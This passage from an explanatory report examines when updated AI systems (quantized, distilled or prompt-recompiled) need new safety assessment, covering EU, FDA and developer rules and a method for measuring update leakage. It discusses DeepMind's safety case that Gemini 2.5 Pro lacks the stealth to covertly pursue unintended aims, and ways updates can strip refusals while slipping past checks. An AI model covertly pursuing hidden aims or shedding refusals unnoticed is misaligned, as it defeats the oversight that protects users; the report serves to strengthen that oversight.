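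Srivastava proposes rules for making these decisions consistently. Each piece of evidence has a list of the components it depends on, each labeled critical, relevant or peripheral. A major change to a critical component makes the evidence invalid, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. The response is one step milder for a relevant component, so a major change requires a retest, and milder again for a peripheral one. If no dependencies are listed, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. When a claim loses its evidence, its status returns to "unresolved", and someone must reconsider the approval. For robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests a similar record that marks a check as stale when a component it relied on changes.

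Srivastava demonstrates the rules on an invented refund agent and says that nobody has yet tested whether they lead to better decisions. The rules' weak point is that they depend on how each change is labeled. If the shop calls its weekly prompt compilation a patch, its refusal tests need only a person's confirmation each week, however much the agent's behavior has changed. Even small edits can do great damage, as when a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The rules also set no limit on how many patches can accumulate. Srivastava leaves that to each organization, and without a limit the gradual drift described earlier could pass through as a long series of patches.

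Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what happens when these dependencies are missing. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers had not intended, because such harm would require both great stealth and awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that the model lacked one or the other. The claim about what the harm requires could still hold after a model update, but the claim about the model's abilities would need to be reassessed after any update that might improve them.

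Outside reviewers examined that case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They couldn't tell whether "the model" included its scaffold, memory and tools, so it was unclear whether a scaffold change would invalidate the case. They also objected that the case relied on the model lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. They recommended that the case state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

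Software could do much of this bookkeeping, since it can compare version numbers and rerun tests. Deciding whether an old claim still applies is harder. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, calls this decision "assurance renewal". It reports little direct evidence on automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems.

### Triggers for a new assessment

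A company that decides for itself when to re-certify has a reason to call most changes minor. Several official rules specify in advance what triggers re-certification, but they apply to different companies and use different triggers.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the voluntary EU code, requires developers of the most advanced models to update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Examples include further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. If a deliberate change undermines the case, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

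The code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which also spares a developer from having to use outside evaluators, is poorly suited to quantized models. A quantized model usually scores a little lower on capability tests, so it easily meets the condition that it score no higher than the reference model, even if it answers many requests that the reference model refuses. Another condition excludes models with known differences, including differences in safety measures, that the developer could reasonably foresee would materially increase the risk. But a developer who hasn't tested refusals after quantization may not know of any such differences.

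Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Prompt compilation involves no training, so it never meets this threshold.

Quantization is also far below the threshold. Wee and colleagues' method took 26 minutes to quantize Llama-2-7B on one A100 chip, which is about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations at the chip's maximum speed. Meta trained the model on two trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. The threshold, a third of that, is more than 50,000 times what the quantization used. Distilling the shop's 20,000 tickets into a model with three billion weights would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations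 if each ticket had 1,000 tokens. The criterion is a reasonable way to decide who should document a model, but changes that remove refusals can use too little compute to meet it.

Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the EU law's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. EU guidance on product rules adds that the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. Schnurr wants the Commission to list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, and suggests distillation, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and changes to safety filters. Quantization is not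 on the list, but it could still count as a substantial modification because the definition depends on a change's effects.

This trigger may not apply until late 2027 or 2028. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them. The change still awaited formal adoption in June, when Schnurr was writing.

U.S. medical device makers can agree on future changes with their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application.

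| Trigger | Who it binds | What sets it off | Does quantization or a new prompt count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models who signed it | A change that materially undermines the earlier risk assessment | Only if the developer considers the effect material |
| One third of compute | Companies that modify another developer's model | The computing power used in the modification | Practically never |
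| Substantial modification | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | If it affects compliance |
| FDA change control plan | Makers of medical devices | A significant change outside the agreed plan | If it is significant and outside the plan |

Developers' own policies also tend to apply when capabilities increase. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers distilled models and incremental updates when their capabilities rise unexpectedly. According to the outside reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is based on the assumption that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. These rules suit risks that grow with capability, but a distilled model that is less capable than its teacher and refuses less often would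 trigger neither.

The shop's customer-service agent probably falls outside all four official triggers, so the shop has to write its own. Simple triggers would require running the full safety suite on the final system whenever the weights, precision, prompt or scaffold changes, and an independent review whenever the agent gains a new power, such as closing accounts.

### Cost, delay and independence

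Independent review is slow. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. If the shop recompiled its prompt weekly and commissioned a similar review each time, it would need about 17 full-time reviewers. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, and OpenAI's releases in September 2026 were closer together than that. OpenAI gave up its October launch when it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*.

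Independent review adds delay, but it brings in people who see the evidence differently. DeepMind's reviewers noticed that the safety case didn't define "severe harm" or the system it covered, gaps that its writers could easily have filled in from memory without noticing. Independent reviewers can still lack access or make mistakes, and these reviewers had little contact with the developer. Since an insider can rerun 3,000 test requests as reliably as an outsider, outside reviewers are probably most useful for checking whether the tests cover the right harms, whether the judge model is accurate and whether the argument holds.

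*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, proposes matching the re-certification effort to the significance of the change. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while changes to core behavior or physical authority may need a new evaluation of the whole system.

Planned-change approval goes further by having an independent evaluator review a plan for future changes once. Changes that stay within the plan need no further review. The shop's plan might allow the weekly compiler to edit product descriptions in the prompt, list the tests every new version must pass against the original agent, and require full re-certification for any other change. Customers get improvements sooner, and the evaluator judges the rules before anyone has a finished product to defend. Approving small changes often may also be safer than approving large ones rarely, because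 the shop can trace and reverse a fault more easily.

All of this assumes that a change stays where its developer said it would. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested the assumption. In their method, a developer declares a region E of inputs before training and publishes a code that prevents later edits to the declaration. Afterwards the old and new models answer the same requests, and the leakage is

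λ = P(the decision changes | the input lies outside E)

The calculation needs no correct answers, because it only compares the two models.

When Usama and Qadir adapted models to medical questions, or taught them a new rule for sorting news, only 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. One medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 9.9 percent of decisions on other subjects. An ordinary gate would have approved it because accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, even though 7.7 percent of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

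The news rule shows how this can happen. Usama and Qadir trained the model to file science and technology stories under business. Business was always option C in the training questions, and the model partly learned to prefer the letter C, even in questions unrelated to news. Shuffling the options reduced leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 percent.

A plan can still work if the training is designed for it. Usama and Qadir penalized the updated model during training for departing from the old model's decisions on unlabeled requests in the format used after deployment. This reduced leakage to between a third and a seventh of its former level for several kinds of update. They could then certify a limit of 5 percent with a few hundred to a few thousand requests, and most of the intended changes survived.

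The certificates covered multiple-choice and similar decisions. In open conversation, processing the unchanged model's requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of its responses, and no update received a certificate. The shop could apply the method to the agent's decision to refuse or answer, but not to everything the agent writes. For quantization, the declared region would be empty because rounding isn't supposed to change any decision.

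A 5 percent limit across ordinary traffic would also do little to protect refusals. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the new agent could comply with every harmful message and change only 0.1 percent of decisions. The shop would need a separate, much stricter limit for harmful requests. Permitted changes add up across updates, so the shop should still compare every version with the original agent.

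Even a change that stays within its approved plan can harm another system. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses software that rates patients' risk before surgery, and its maker follows an approved plan to improve its accuracy for elderly patients. A second system, validated on the old ratings, uses the ratings to decide how early to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. The second system's warnings could become less reliable even though it hasn't changed. The hospital would discover this only by testing the two systems together.
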